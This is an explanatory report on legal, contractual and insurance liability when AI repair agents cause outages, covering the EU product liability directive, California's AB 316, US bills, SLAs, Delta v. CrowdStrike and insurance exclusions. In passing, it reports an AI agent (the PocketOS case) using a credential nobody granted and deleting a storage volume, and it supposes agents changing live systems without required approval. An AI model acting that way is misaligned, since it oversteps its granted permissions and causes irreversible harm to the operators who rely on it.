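The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient is unlikely to have the tool's logs, but can ask the court to order disclosure after presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if it includes thousands of lines of an agent's commands.

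The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

In technically complex cases, a court can go further and presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, even after disclosure. The AI supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. It would benefit from keeping good records, because it will find a presumption hard to rebut if it can't explain what its tool did.

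#### Updates

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by software that remains within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or if the manufacturer failed to provide an update needed for safety. A software maker can therefore be liable for releasing a bad patch or for leaving a dangerous flaw unpatched. The directive does not itself require companies to issue updates. A manufacturer is in a stronger position if the owner failed to install an available update.

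The start date is harder to apply to software that changes every week. A tool that an AI supplier sold in 2025 generally remains under the old law, but an update that substantially modifies it can count as placing it on the market again. Replacing the underlying model with a much more powerful one might qualify. Courts have yet to decide how large a change must be to count as substantial.

#### National law

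A directive takes effect mainly through the laws that each member state passes, so a claimant has to check the law of the relevant country. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing these laws. If a country misses the deadline, the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. A national court would interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as it could, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

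National laws can also differ. The directive lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may withhold that defence in some circumstances. This difference could matter a great deal for AI models, since their developers may say that a failure was impossible to foresee.

The directive does not replace national negligence law, which the café would still need. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt.

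### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach. The state's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) (AB 316) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the model developer, the AI supplier and the operator. It has applied since 1 January 2026.

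Defendants keep all their other defences and can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from the state's labour federation and opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group.

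In the payments case, the processor could not defend itself just by saying that its tool chose the retries by itself. It could argue that the AI supplier hid a known danger, and the supplier could reply that the engineer saw the overloaded database and clicked Approve. A jury could then divide the fault between the two companies. The processor could also argue that the outage was not foreseeable, but this would be a weak argument for a company that runs payment systems.

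Foreseeability would be a better defence for the model developer. The developer may have known that its model sometimes gives bad technical advice, but it had no way of knowing about this database. A court would have to decide how specific the foreseen harm must be, because AB 316 does not specify this.

AB 316 does little for the café because it creates no new right to compensation, and California's courts would still apply the financial-loss rule. The law mostly helps people who already have a valid claim, by preventing companies from treating the AI as a separate wrongdoer with no money to pay them.

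### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law is better than new regulation. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law does not reliably hold them liable, as the café's claim shows. In October, a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but such an instruction does not give victims the right to sue.

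Some members of Congress want to make developers liable by statute. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley took a position at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A developer's liability would depend on whether it had put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities. The bill would not cover harm that an agent does to a payment system it has permission to change.

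Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc says it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The café would be a third party, but it would benefit only if lost sales counted as harm.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would mainly set safety rules for the most advanced models. The first description of the bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) promised civil penalties, which companies pay to the government and not to victims. The three representatives released a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the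 bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer and is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The words "unintended actions" fit the PocketOS failure better than the payments failure. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to search for a credential and delete a storage volume, so the deletion was clearly unintended. The payments tool did what the engineer approved, and only the effect was unintended. A processor relying on this provision would have to persuade a court that it covers an approved action with an unintended effect.

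Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in the RISE Act, which would shield developers from liability if they publish information about how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The rationale is that professionals who know a tool's limits should remain responsible for how they use it. That is reasonable if the published information would help them spot a bad answer, but the payments engineer would have learned nothing about retries from a general account of a model's training.

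### The case for holding the operator liable

The operator chooses the tool, sets its permissions and knows its own systems. It can stage a change, watch the results and roll it back. It also profits from faster repairs. Amazon's "user error" explanation for its December 2025 interruption depends on this reasoning, and Lummis's bill would write part of it into law.

The main objection is that operators have little control over the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, argues that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test or safeguard the models. A regional hospital, for example, is in no position to investigate why a model recommends a certain repair or to negotiate with a company many times its size.

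But an operator can sometimes limit the damage a model does without understanding the model. The processor could have capped the retry limit without knowing anything about neural networks, so on the facts of the payments case, it is the best candidate to bear most of the loss. The argument is weaker when the defect is hidden inside the tool. If the tool had displayed a lower retry limit than the one it applied, for instance, the engineer could not have discovered this, however careful they were.

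### The case for holding the AI supplier liable

The AI supplier turns a model's output into a proposal and decides what the approver sees. It can also prevent the same failure at many companies at once. Suppose the supplier could build a retry limit into its tool for $50,000. If 500 operators use the tool and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a $3 million outage that the limit would prevent, their combined expected loss is $1.5 million a year. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which here could well be the supplier.

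Helen Nissenbaum, who described the four obstacles to accountability, has also argued that some software producers should be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care.

Suppliers can reply that they don't know each customer's systems, and that a limit low enough to be safe for one database may be too low to be useful for another. They would also have to charge careful operators more to cover the losses of careless ones. One answer is to require each operator to set its own limits before the tool can run unattended, and to reduce a careless operator's compensation in proportion to its fault.

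A supplier can also argue that a trained engineer was free to reject the proposal. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected a similar defence, that users can check the answers for themselves. The defence is stronger for a repair tool because an on-call engineer is more qualified to check than the average search user, and the tool explicitly asks for approval. It would be much weaker if the supplier had advertised that its tool saves engineers the trouble of investigating.

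In the payments case, the supplier's share of the loss should depend on the information available to its tool. The supplier should bear a substantial share if the tool had measured the load on the database and still proposed more retries without a warning. The supplier's share should be smaller if the processor had not connected the tool to those measurements.

### The case for holding the model developer liable

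Some lawyers doubt that negligence is suitable for AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether it is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose every precaution worth its cost would still leave a 0.02% chance of a $3 million loss per fix. Under negligence, the victims bear that expected loss of $600 per fix because nobody was careless. Under strict liability, a defendant making 200 fixes a month would expect to pay $120,000 a month, which gives it a reason to make fewer risky fixes as well as to make each one carefully.

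In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying strict liability under an existing doctrine for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with explosives. However, the doctrine mainly covers injury and property damage, and changing a retry limit hardly seems as dangerous as blasting.

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model laws for US states. One (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. In the hospital example, suppose the patient's injury costs $1 million and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the AI supplier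 and 40% to the model developer. If the supplier is bankrupt, the developer pays the whole $1 million. This protects the patient, but the developer may reasonably object to paying for a tool it did not design.

The other bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would impose strict liability on developers only for catastrophic harm. It would exempt the companies that deploy the models and void any contract requiring those companies to reimburse the developer. A $3 million payments outage would probably not qualify as a catastrophe.

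Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability for AI to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay for anyone it hurts. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for failed repairs anyway may prefer to run the repair service itself and keep the profit. The concern about open-source AI is also serious, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't monitor or withdraw every copy.

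Critics also say that strict liability would slow innovation. LawAI, a think tank, considers this the strongest argument against it but replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, and should still be able to profit if their AI systems do more good than harm. That holds only if developers can charge for enough of the good they do. A repair tool that prevents a thousand outages saves money for cafés that never pay the developer, so a developer that paid for all the harm but earned little of the benefit might offer less of a useful service.

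The developer has the weakest connection to the loss in the payments case. It could not see the database and did not design the approval screen, and more retries would have been good advice in other circumstances. It would bear more responsibility if it had known from its own tests that the model often recommended retries for overloaded systems and had not told the AI supplier. PocketOS had a stronger complaint about the model, because an agent that uses a credential nobody gave it is behaving badly in almost any setting.

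Dividing the loss among these companies would still not help the café in most of the United States or in England. The café would need an exception to the financial-loss rule or a new law that counted lost sales as harm.

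## What reliability contracts promise and what they exclude

Unlike the café, the bank has a contract with the payments processor, so it only has to show that the processor broke a promise, not that anyone was careless. The promise of 99.95% availability makes a breach easy to show, but other clauses determine how much the bank can recover.

### Availability targets and service credits

The availability target is usually part of a service level agreement (SLA), which sets measurable standards and the remedies for missing them. The five-hour outage lowered the month's availability to 99.31%. Suppose the SLA gives the bank a service credit, a discount on future bills, worth 25% of the monthly fee when availability is between 99% and 99.95%. The bank would receive $50,000, or 1.7% of its $3 million loss. The credit is small because it is based on the fee rather than the damage, but the bank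 doesn't have to prove any loss to get it.

A general clause in AWS's service terms provides an even smaller credit. Customers can request a credit equal to what AWS charged them while a service was unavailable, which would be $1,389 in the payments case. Many individual AWS services have their own SLAs with larger credits.

Credits that rise in steps can also influence decisions during an outage. If nothing else goes wrong that month, the processor owes the bank no credit for 21 minutes of downtime, but owes $50,000 for 22 minutes. The credit stays the same until availability falls below 99%, which takes 7.2 hours of downtime. The pressure on the approver is therefore greatest in the first few minutes, when engineers know least about the fault. These terms may reward approving a risky fix after 90 seconds.

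Much depends on how the SLA defines downtime. If it counts only payments that fail completely, not slow ones, the processor had used none of its 21.6 minutes of allowed downtime when the engineer approved the retries, and nobody had a contractual reason to hurry. Many SLAs also exclude maintenance. The processor might argue that restarting the database was emergency maintenance, which is plausible for the restart but not for the five hours that followed.

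SLAs also usually exclude failures that the customer caused. *Microsoft 365 Was Down for Hours* (Sunny K S, 2026) lists the customer's own configuration among the problems that may not qualify for a credit from Microsoft. A similar exclusion could hurt operators that let a cloud provider's AI agent repair their systems. If the agent changes a setting in the operator's account and the service fails, the provider could blame the operator's configuration, even though the provider's own tool chose the setting. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

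### Damages beyond the credit

The bank can claim more than $50,000 only if the credit is not its *sole remedy*. Under a sole-remedy clause, which providers often ask for, the customer accepts the credit and gives up any other claim for the same failure.

Otherwise, the bank can sue for damages, but the contract probably excludes some kinds of loss and caps the total for the rest. The standard terms of CrowdStrike, the security company that Delta Air Lines is suing, do both. Neither side owes the other for "lost profits, revenue, or savings", lost data or consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach), even if the losses were foreseeable. The terms also cap what either side owes at the total fees for the product over the subscription term.

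Suppose the bank's $3 million loss consists of $2.2 million in lost revenue and $800,000 in costs, such as overtime and correcting failed payments by hand. If the processor's liability is capped at 12 months' fees ($2.4 million) and the contract does not exclude lost revenue, the bank recovers $2.4 million and bears the other $600,000. If the contract does exclude lost revenue, the bank recovers at most $800,000. That is already below the cap, so doubling the cap without removing the exclusion would not increase the bank's recovery.

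Even the $800,000 is open to dispute because lawyers often disagree about which losses are consequential. If the bank refunds customers' late fees, for example, the refunds could count as a direct cost of the outage or as a consequential loss. The parties can avoid this argument by listing in advance the costs the bank may recover.

One cap may also have to cover several failures. Under CrowdStrike's terms, making more claims does not raise the limit. If the processor's contract had the same rule, the bank could recover only what remained of the $2.4 million for a second failed fix in the same year.

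### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A lawsuit in Canada may show whether customers can recover more than a credit after a major outage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, began to fail worldwide, along with other Microsoft 365 products. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, although Redmond's own organisation had trouble for nearly 18 hours. Microsoft says the outage had nothing to do with AI.

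*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to its gateway servers. The update passed load tests that focused on weaker hardware, but the defect was worse on newer machines. The defect caused no outage until November, when traffic rose while almost 14% of the servers' capacity was out of service. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80% of them had stopped responding. Waiting traffic then overwhelmed the servers again as they came back, much as the retries did in the payments case. Microsoft's usual rollback could not quickly remove a defect that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

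Microsoft promises 99.9% availability for Exchange Online. If availability falls below that level, it credits customers 25% of the monthly fee, rising to 50% below 99% and 100% below 95%. It measures downtime in user-minutes, so the number of affected users matters as well as the duration. If everyone at a company lost email for the full 23 hours and 50 minutes, availability that month was 96.7% and the company could claim 50%. If the outage affected only 30% of its users, availability was just over 99% and the company could claim 25%. A 100% credit would require an outage of more than 36 hours for every user.

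To receive these credits, each company has to apply and show that the outage affected its own users. A company that pays $8 a month for each of its 100 employees would receive a $400 credit at the 50% rate. If each employee lost one hour of work worth $40, the company would have lost $4,000, ten times the credit.

*Microsoft Hit With Lawsuit in Canada Over Global Outage* (Percival, 2026) reports that Diamond & Diamond Lawyers filed a proposed class action in Ontario on 16 November. The named claimant, Metus Lykos Debt Law, says it lost revenue and paid employees who could not work. It accuses Microsoft of breach of contract, negligence, gross negligence and unfair business practices. The lawyers estimate more than C$100 million in economic damage across Canada, based on a hypothetical calculation. No judge has yet certified the case as a class action, and Microsoft had not filed a response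 when Percival wrote.

Diamond & Diamond argues that consumer protection law may override some of Microsoft's contractual limits. That would help individuals more than companies, because Ontario's consumer protection statute generally does not cover purchases made for business purposes. The named claimant is a business. Canadian courts can also refuse to enforce an exclusion that was unconscionable when the parties agreed to it, or that conflicts with an overriding public policy. A company that accepted standard terms for its email would probably struggle to prove either.

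The gross negligence allegation also looks weak on the facts Microsoft has published. Gross negligence normally requires an extreme lack of care, and Microsoft tested the update, although on the wrong machines. Evidence that engineers knew about the gap in testing could strengthen the allegation.

### What AI suppliers promise about their fixes

In the payments case, the processor will want its AI supplier to cover some of what the processor owes the bank. To do that, it will need to identify a promise the supplier broke, but suppliers promise very little about the quality of a fix.

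Autonoma sells AI agents that write code, security fixes and runbooks. It provides their output "AS IS" and does not warrant that the output is correct, secure, complete or suitable. Under its terms, the "Customer must review all Generated Outputs before production deployment or implementation" and is solely responsible for testing code and confirming operational changes.

A review clause like this suits a tool that only gives advice, but it makes little sense for an agent that applies a fix and reports afterwards. An operator that let the agent act alone would breach the clause with every repair. The supplier could then argue in its defence that nobody had reviewed the fix, even if it had advertised the tool as a way to avoid waking an engineer at night.

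Model developers set similar conditions. Anthropic's terms, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them. The review condition is less strict than Autonoma's rule because the customer decides when a person needs to review the output.

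When an AI supplier builds a repair tool on such a model, the supplier is the developer's customer, and the operator is the supplier's customer. Each contract makes the customer responsible for checking, so in the payments case the duty falls to an engineer who has 90 seconds to do it. Of everyone in this chain, that engineer knows the least about how the model works, though probably the most about the database.

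A broader clause in the AWS customer agreement makes customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not they authorised them, unless AWS caused the activity by breaking the agreement. An AI agent that repairs an operator's systems on AWS normally works inside the operator's account, so the operator is responsible for its mistakes by default. To use the exception, the operator would have to identify a term that AWS broke. A bad recommendation would break a term only if AWS had promised good recommendations.

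For years, cloud companies have secured their infrastructure while customers secure what they put on it. In SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), industry analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue that AI agents need a similar division of responsibility that also establishes who can stop an agent and who pays when it goes wrong.

#### Warranties

A *warranty* is a promise about the quality of a product. CrowdStrike's standard terms show how a seemingly generous warranty might apply to AI. The company promises that its product will operate "without Error" during the subscription, but defines an error as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the product's documentation describes.

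A faulty AI-generated fix could fall outside that definition in two ways. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the supplier may not be able to reproduce a bad proposal. And if the documentation warns that the tool makes mistakes, a mistake is consistent with the documentation. An operator that wanted a useful warranty would need to define failure differently, for example as any change outside the limits it had set for the tool.

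The remedy is also modest. CrowdStrike must try to correct the error, or end the licence and refund the unused part of the fee. If the processor had prepaid its AI supplier at $5,000 a month and had four months left, a refund on these terms would be $20,000.

A contract may not cover use in dangerous systems. CrowdStrike states that its products are not for operating nuclear facilities, air traffic control, communication systems or life support, or for any use in which failure could cause death, serious injury or property damage. An AI supplier with the same clause could answer a hospital's claim by arguing that the hospital should not have used the tool for that purpose.

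#### Indemnities and guarantees

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually when a third party sues them. If the café sued the processor, an indemnity from the AI supplier could in principle cover the processor's legal costs and any damages. But software companies commonly limit indemnities to claims that their products infringe someone's intellectual property, as CrowdStrike's standard terms do.

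In August 2026, AWS added its DevOps Agent to its list of "Indemnified Generative AI Services", according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Indemnities for AI output normally cover copyright and similar claims, so the label is no reason to expect AWS to pay for a failed repair.

Suppliers could go further and guarantee results. CrowdStrike does this in a limited way for Falcon Complete, a service in which its own staff manage a customer's security. In a filing for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike says that the service's warranty covers certain costs if a customer suffers a security breach, and that it has bought insurance against those payments. The warranty shows that a supplier can promise money for a bad outcome when it controls enough of the work and can insure the risk, although it doesn't guarantee that any particular fix will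 work. An AI supplier might offer something similar for a short list of repairs, such as rolling back a release, if the operator let the tool check the result.

According to the filing, CrowdStrike has sometimes agreed to other warranties and indemnities. Large customers can negotiate, so standard terms are a poor guide to what a major bank signs.

### The processor's claim against its supplier

The processor pays its AI supplier $5,000 a month. If their contract also caps liability at 12 months' fees, the processor can recover at most $60,000, however much it owes the bank.

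| What the bank can claim | Bank recovers | Bank bears | Most the supplier pays the processor | Least the processor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit only | $50,000 | $2,950,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Damages up to the cap, excluding lost revenue | $800,000 | $2,200,000 | $60,000 | $740,000 |
| Damages up to the cap, including lost revenue | $2,400,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $2,340,000 |
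| Damages without a cap | $3,000,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $2,940,000 |

A better contract for the bank shifts the loss to the processor, but almost none of it to the supplier that built the tool. The processor would probably recover less from the supplier than the table suggests, because it would first have to show that the supplier broke a promise, and the supplier could reply that money paid to the bank is a consequential loss.

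The supplier can try to recover its own payment from the model developer. That claim would face similar difficulties, because terms like Anthropic's leave the supplier to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose.

Suppliers have a good argument for low caps. Suppose this one has 500 customers paying $60,000 a year each, for total revenue of $30 million. It could survive one $3 million claim. But all its customers use the same tool, so one bad update could cause similar outages at all 500, which would cost $1.5 billion, or 50 years' revenue. A consultant who gives one client bad advice does not face this risk. The supplier also cannot tell how much an outage would cost each customer, while the processor knows what it has promised the bank and can insure against losses above the cap.

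This argument supports a limit on the supplier's total exposure better than a limit of $60,000 per customer. If each customer has a 0.1% chance a year of a $3 million outage, raising the cap to $3 million would cost the supplier an average of $2,940 per customer a year, about 5% of the fee. The supplier could offer that cap and separately limit its total payments for any single event to, say, $20 million. Customers would still be exposed to a mass failure but would be much better protected against an isolated one.

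Low limits also weaken the incentive to be careful. If the credit is the bank's sole remedy, the $2,000 staged rollout saves the processor only $100 in expected payments to the bank. Fear of losing the bank as a customer probably motivates the processor more than anything in the SLA. A small AI supplier with one very large customer may feel the same pressure, but a cloud company with millions of customers has less reason to worry about losing one.

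### Gross negligence and *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

A liability cap may not protect a company that was grossly negligent. Some contracts state this exception, and courts in some places impose it. CrowdStrike's standard cap has exceptions for indemnities, unpaid fees and intellectual property infringement, but none for gross negligence. However, the cap applies only as far as the law permits, so the governing law can still override it.

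The standard for gross negligence varies. Under Georgia's statute, it means failing to take even the slight care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. New York's highest court required something closer to recklessness in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). An alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper, wrongly believing that the building's system was out of service. The court let the claimants try to prove gross negligence despite the limits on liability in the company's contract. English courts usually ask whether a limit in a company's standard terms is reasonable, rather than relying on a separate category of gross negligence.

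*Delta v. CrowdStrike* may show whether a faulty update can meet Georgia's standard. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says it lost more than $500 million. It accuses CrowdStrike of releasing the update with almost no testing and sending it to every customer at once instead of in stages. Nobody has suggested that AI wrote the update, but the questions about testing and consent also arise for AI-generated fixes.

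On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia ruled that Delta could try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. She noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, she also allowed a claim of computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. She narrowed the fraud claim and was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those in the contract.

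News outlets interpreted the ruling differently. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* said that the judge had thrown out the most serious claims and that the contract would probably cap any damages. It listed product liability among the rejected claims, but CRN reports that Delta had already withdrawn that claim.

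The ruling only gave Delta a chance to prove its case. As Transportation Today points out, a Georgia court can dismiss a claim this early only if it is certain the claim cannot succeed. Claims of gross negligence often survive this stage. In 2025, for example, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss one against Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, over its handling of security credentials.

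The size of the damages cap matters as much as who is at fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs a security company, told Security Management that such limits can leave a customer with a "nominal victory" that costs more in legal fees than it brings in.

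A cap on damages does not limit what a supplier spends on defending lawsuits and answering investigators. CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters for the three months to April 2026. That is more than its lawyer expects it to owe Delta. Such costs give suppliers some reason to prevent failures even when their contracts protect them.

CrowdStrike countersued Delta in October 2024, blaming the airline's negligence for the number of cancellations. It says Delta had outdated systems and refused offers of help. An AI supplier could make the same argument about an operator whose database had no protection against retries.

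The case is unresolved, and the two sides are still exchanging evidence, according to CrowdStrike's filing for the quarter to April 2026. On 20 May 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of air passengers' lawsuit against CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. CrowdStrike has offered some customers small settlements, which its insurers are covering. United Airlines claimed on its own insurance instead of suing CrowdStrike, and says that all but one of its cyber insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

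#### Could a failed AI-generated fix escape the cap?

Delta's trespass claim is the part of its case that most resembles a dispute about an AI agent. Suppose an operator configures a tool to require approval for changes, but the tool changes a live system without it. Like Delta, the operator could say that it had refused permission for that kind of change. But Judge Ellerbe let the claim proceed partly because Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly accessed its computers without authorisation. The supplier of an AI agent may not know when the agent exceeds its permissions, so the operator might need to show that the supplier had seen the same behaviour in other customers' systems and left the tool running.

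In the payments case, the bank could argue that the processor was grossly negligent because it applied the higher retry limit to every payment at once, with no trial. This argument closely resembles Delta's complaint about staged releases. But the engineer read the proposal, looked at the database and believed the change would help, which probably amounts to at least slight care. The bank would have a stronger case if the tool had acted alone on a system this important, or if the processor had ignored earlier incidents in which retries had overloaded the same database.

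If the bank succeeded, the processor could owe the full $3 million. It could still recover at most $60,000 from the AI supplier unless it proved that the supplier had also been grossly negligent. The evidence that the processor had ignored earlier incidents would not help prove this, and the supplier would use it to argue that the outage was the processor's fault.

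## Which losses insurers cover and which they exclude

The processor in the payments case could owe the bank up to $3 million and recover at most $60,000 from its AI supplier. Insurance might pay much of the difference, but companies buy separate types of cover for different losses. The type that replaces a company's lost income does not pay what it owes customers.

### Technology errors and omissions

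Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) pays when customers claim compensation for a technology company's mistakes. The insurer Corvus's wording covers any "act, error, omission, neglect" in providing technology services, and any unintentional breach of a written contract. This applies even if someone authorised the change, so the engineer's approval of the retries should qualify. If the tool had acted alone, the processor could cite its own error in letting the tool raise the limit without a ceiling.

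There is no waiting period. The bank has to make its claim while the policy is in force, and the processor has to report it in time. The processor then pays the retention, a fixed first part of the loss, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Legal costs count towards that limit.

Some exclusions could still leave the processor with uninsured losses. Corvus does not pay for the "return or offset of fees", which probably rules out service credits. It also excludes claims arising from financial services, and an insurer might argue that payment processing is a financial service. The processor should settle this before it buys the policy. A hospital would need different insurance for a patient's injury, because this policy excludes bodily injury.

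### Cyber cover for system failure

Cyber insurance developed mainly to cover hacking, but many policies now also cover system failure, meaning an interruption that no attacker caused. They pay for the policyholder's lost profit and unavoidable running costs.

Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* defines a system failure as "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems". An authorised but mistaken change can meet this definition, because the engineer planned the change but not the outage. The insurer could reasonably say that the brief restart of the database was planned but that the five hours that followed were not.

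Corvus instead lists the causes it accepts. The relevant cause is an error by an employee or senior executive, and an employee must be a "natural person". A bad fix that an engineer approved counts as such an error. A bad fix that an agent applied by itself counts only if the processor can trace the outage to a person's mistake, such as granting an overly broad permission. An operator that switches its tool from review mode to autonomous mode could therefore weaken its cover even if the policy stays the same.

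Cover for hacking is also hard to apply to an agent that uses access its operator deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. The PocketOS deletion looks more like a security breach, because the agent used a credential for a purpose nobody had approved. But Corvus defines unauthorised use as use by a person, and an agent may not count as one.

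Interruption cover also has a waiting period, and Corvus does not insure income lost during it. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), which covers a small English council, has an eight-hour waiting period, and a 2023–24 policy from BCS Insurance Company has a ten-hour one. The payments outage lasted five hours, so neither policy would cover any of it. For a 13-hour outage like the one reported at AWS, the first would cover five hours and the second three.

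A shorter waiting period would help the processor only a little. Both Corvus and Beazley exclude liability to third parties from interruption losses, and under Beazley's guidance, service credits do not count as an extra expense.

### Interruption caused by a supplier

The bank could claim on its own policy if it had bought contingent (or dependent) business interruption cover, which insures against failures at suppliers. If the waiting period is two hours and the bank's $2.2 million in lost revenue was spread evenly over the outage, the three hours after it account for $1.32 million. The insurer would pay the lost profit and unavoidable costs within that amount. Beazley does not count sales that are "delayed but not lost", so payments that customers made the next morning would reduce the claim.

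Beazley's wording requires the supplier to have a written contract with the policyholder. The bank has one with the processor, but the café does not, so the café could buy this cover and still receive nothing.

Corvus covers a supplier's mistake only if one of the supplier's employees made it, so the bank would need to know whether a person or an AI agent applied the fix, and the processor has the records that would show this. Arch Insurance's *Arch CyPro Policy* has separate entries for security breaches and system failures, each with its own limit. Buyers have to check both, because a company could be insured against hackers at a supplier but not against the supplier's own errors.

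This kind of cover would not pay for the processor's losses from a bad fix by its AI supplier's tool, because the supplier's systems kept running and the database that failed was the processor's own.

### Directors' liability

Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) pays when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. It has no waiting period and would not pay the processor's debt to the bank. But shareholders might sue if executives had told investors the AI tool could not disrupt payments and the share price fell after the outage. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* cites *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, a shareholder lawsuit over statements about a company's AI capabilities. In such a case, the engineer's mistaken approval would matter mainly as evidence of what the executives knew or failed to supervise.

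### The exclusions introduced for 2026

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI failures the same way as other failures. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage to that of hacking losses, which insurers unknowingly covered 20 years ago and later excluded.

In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising part, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work. All three define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to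 create content or responses", including code, so the definition includes any repair tool built on a language model.

These forms change general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and physical damage, so they make almost no difference to the payments case. They could matter a great deal to a company whose AI-written patch made heating controllers catch fire. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If so, an operator could not avoid the exclusion just by calling the fire "user error", as Amazon described its December 2025 interruption. But courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and nobody yet knows how they will read this one.

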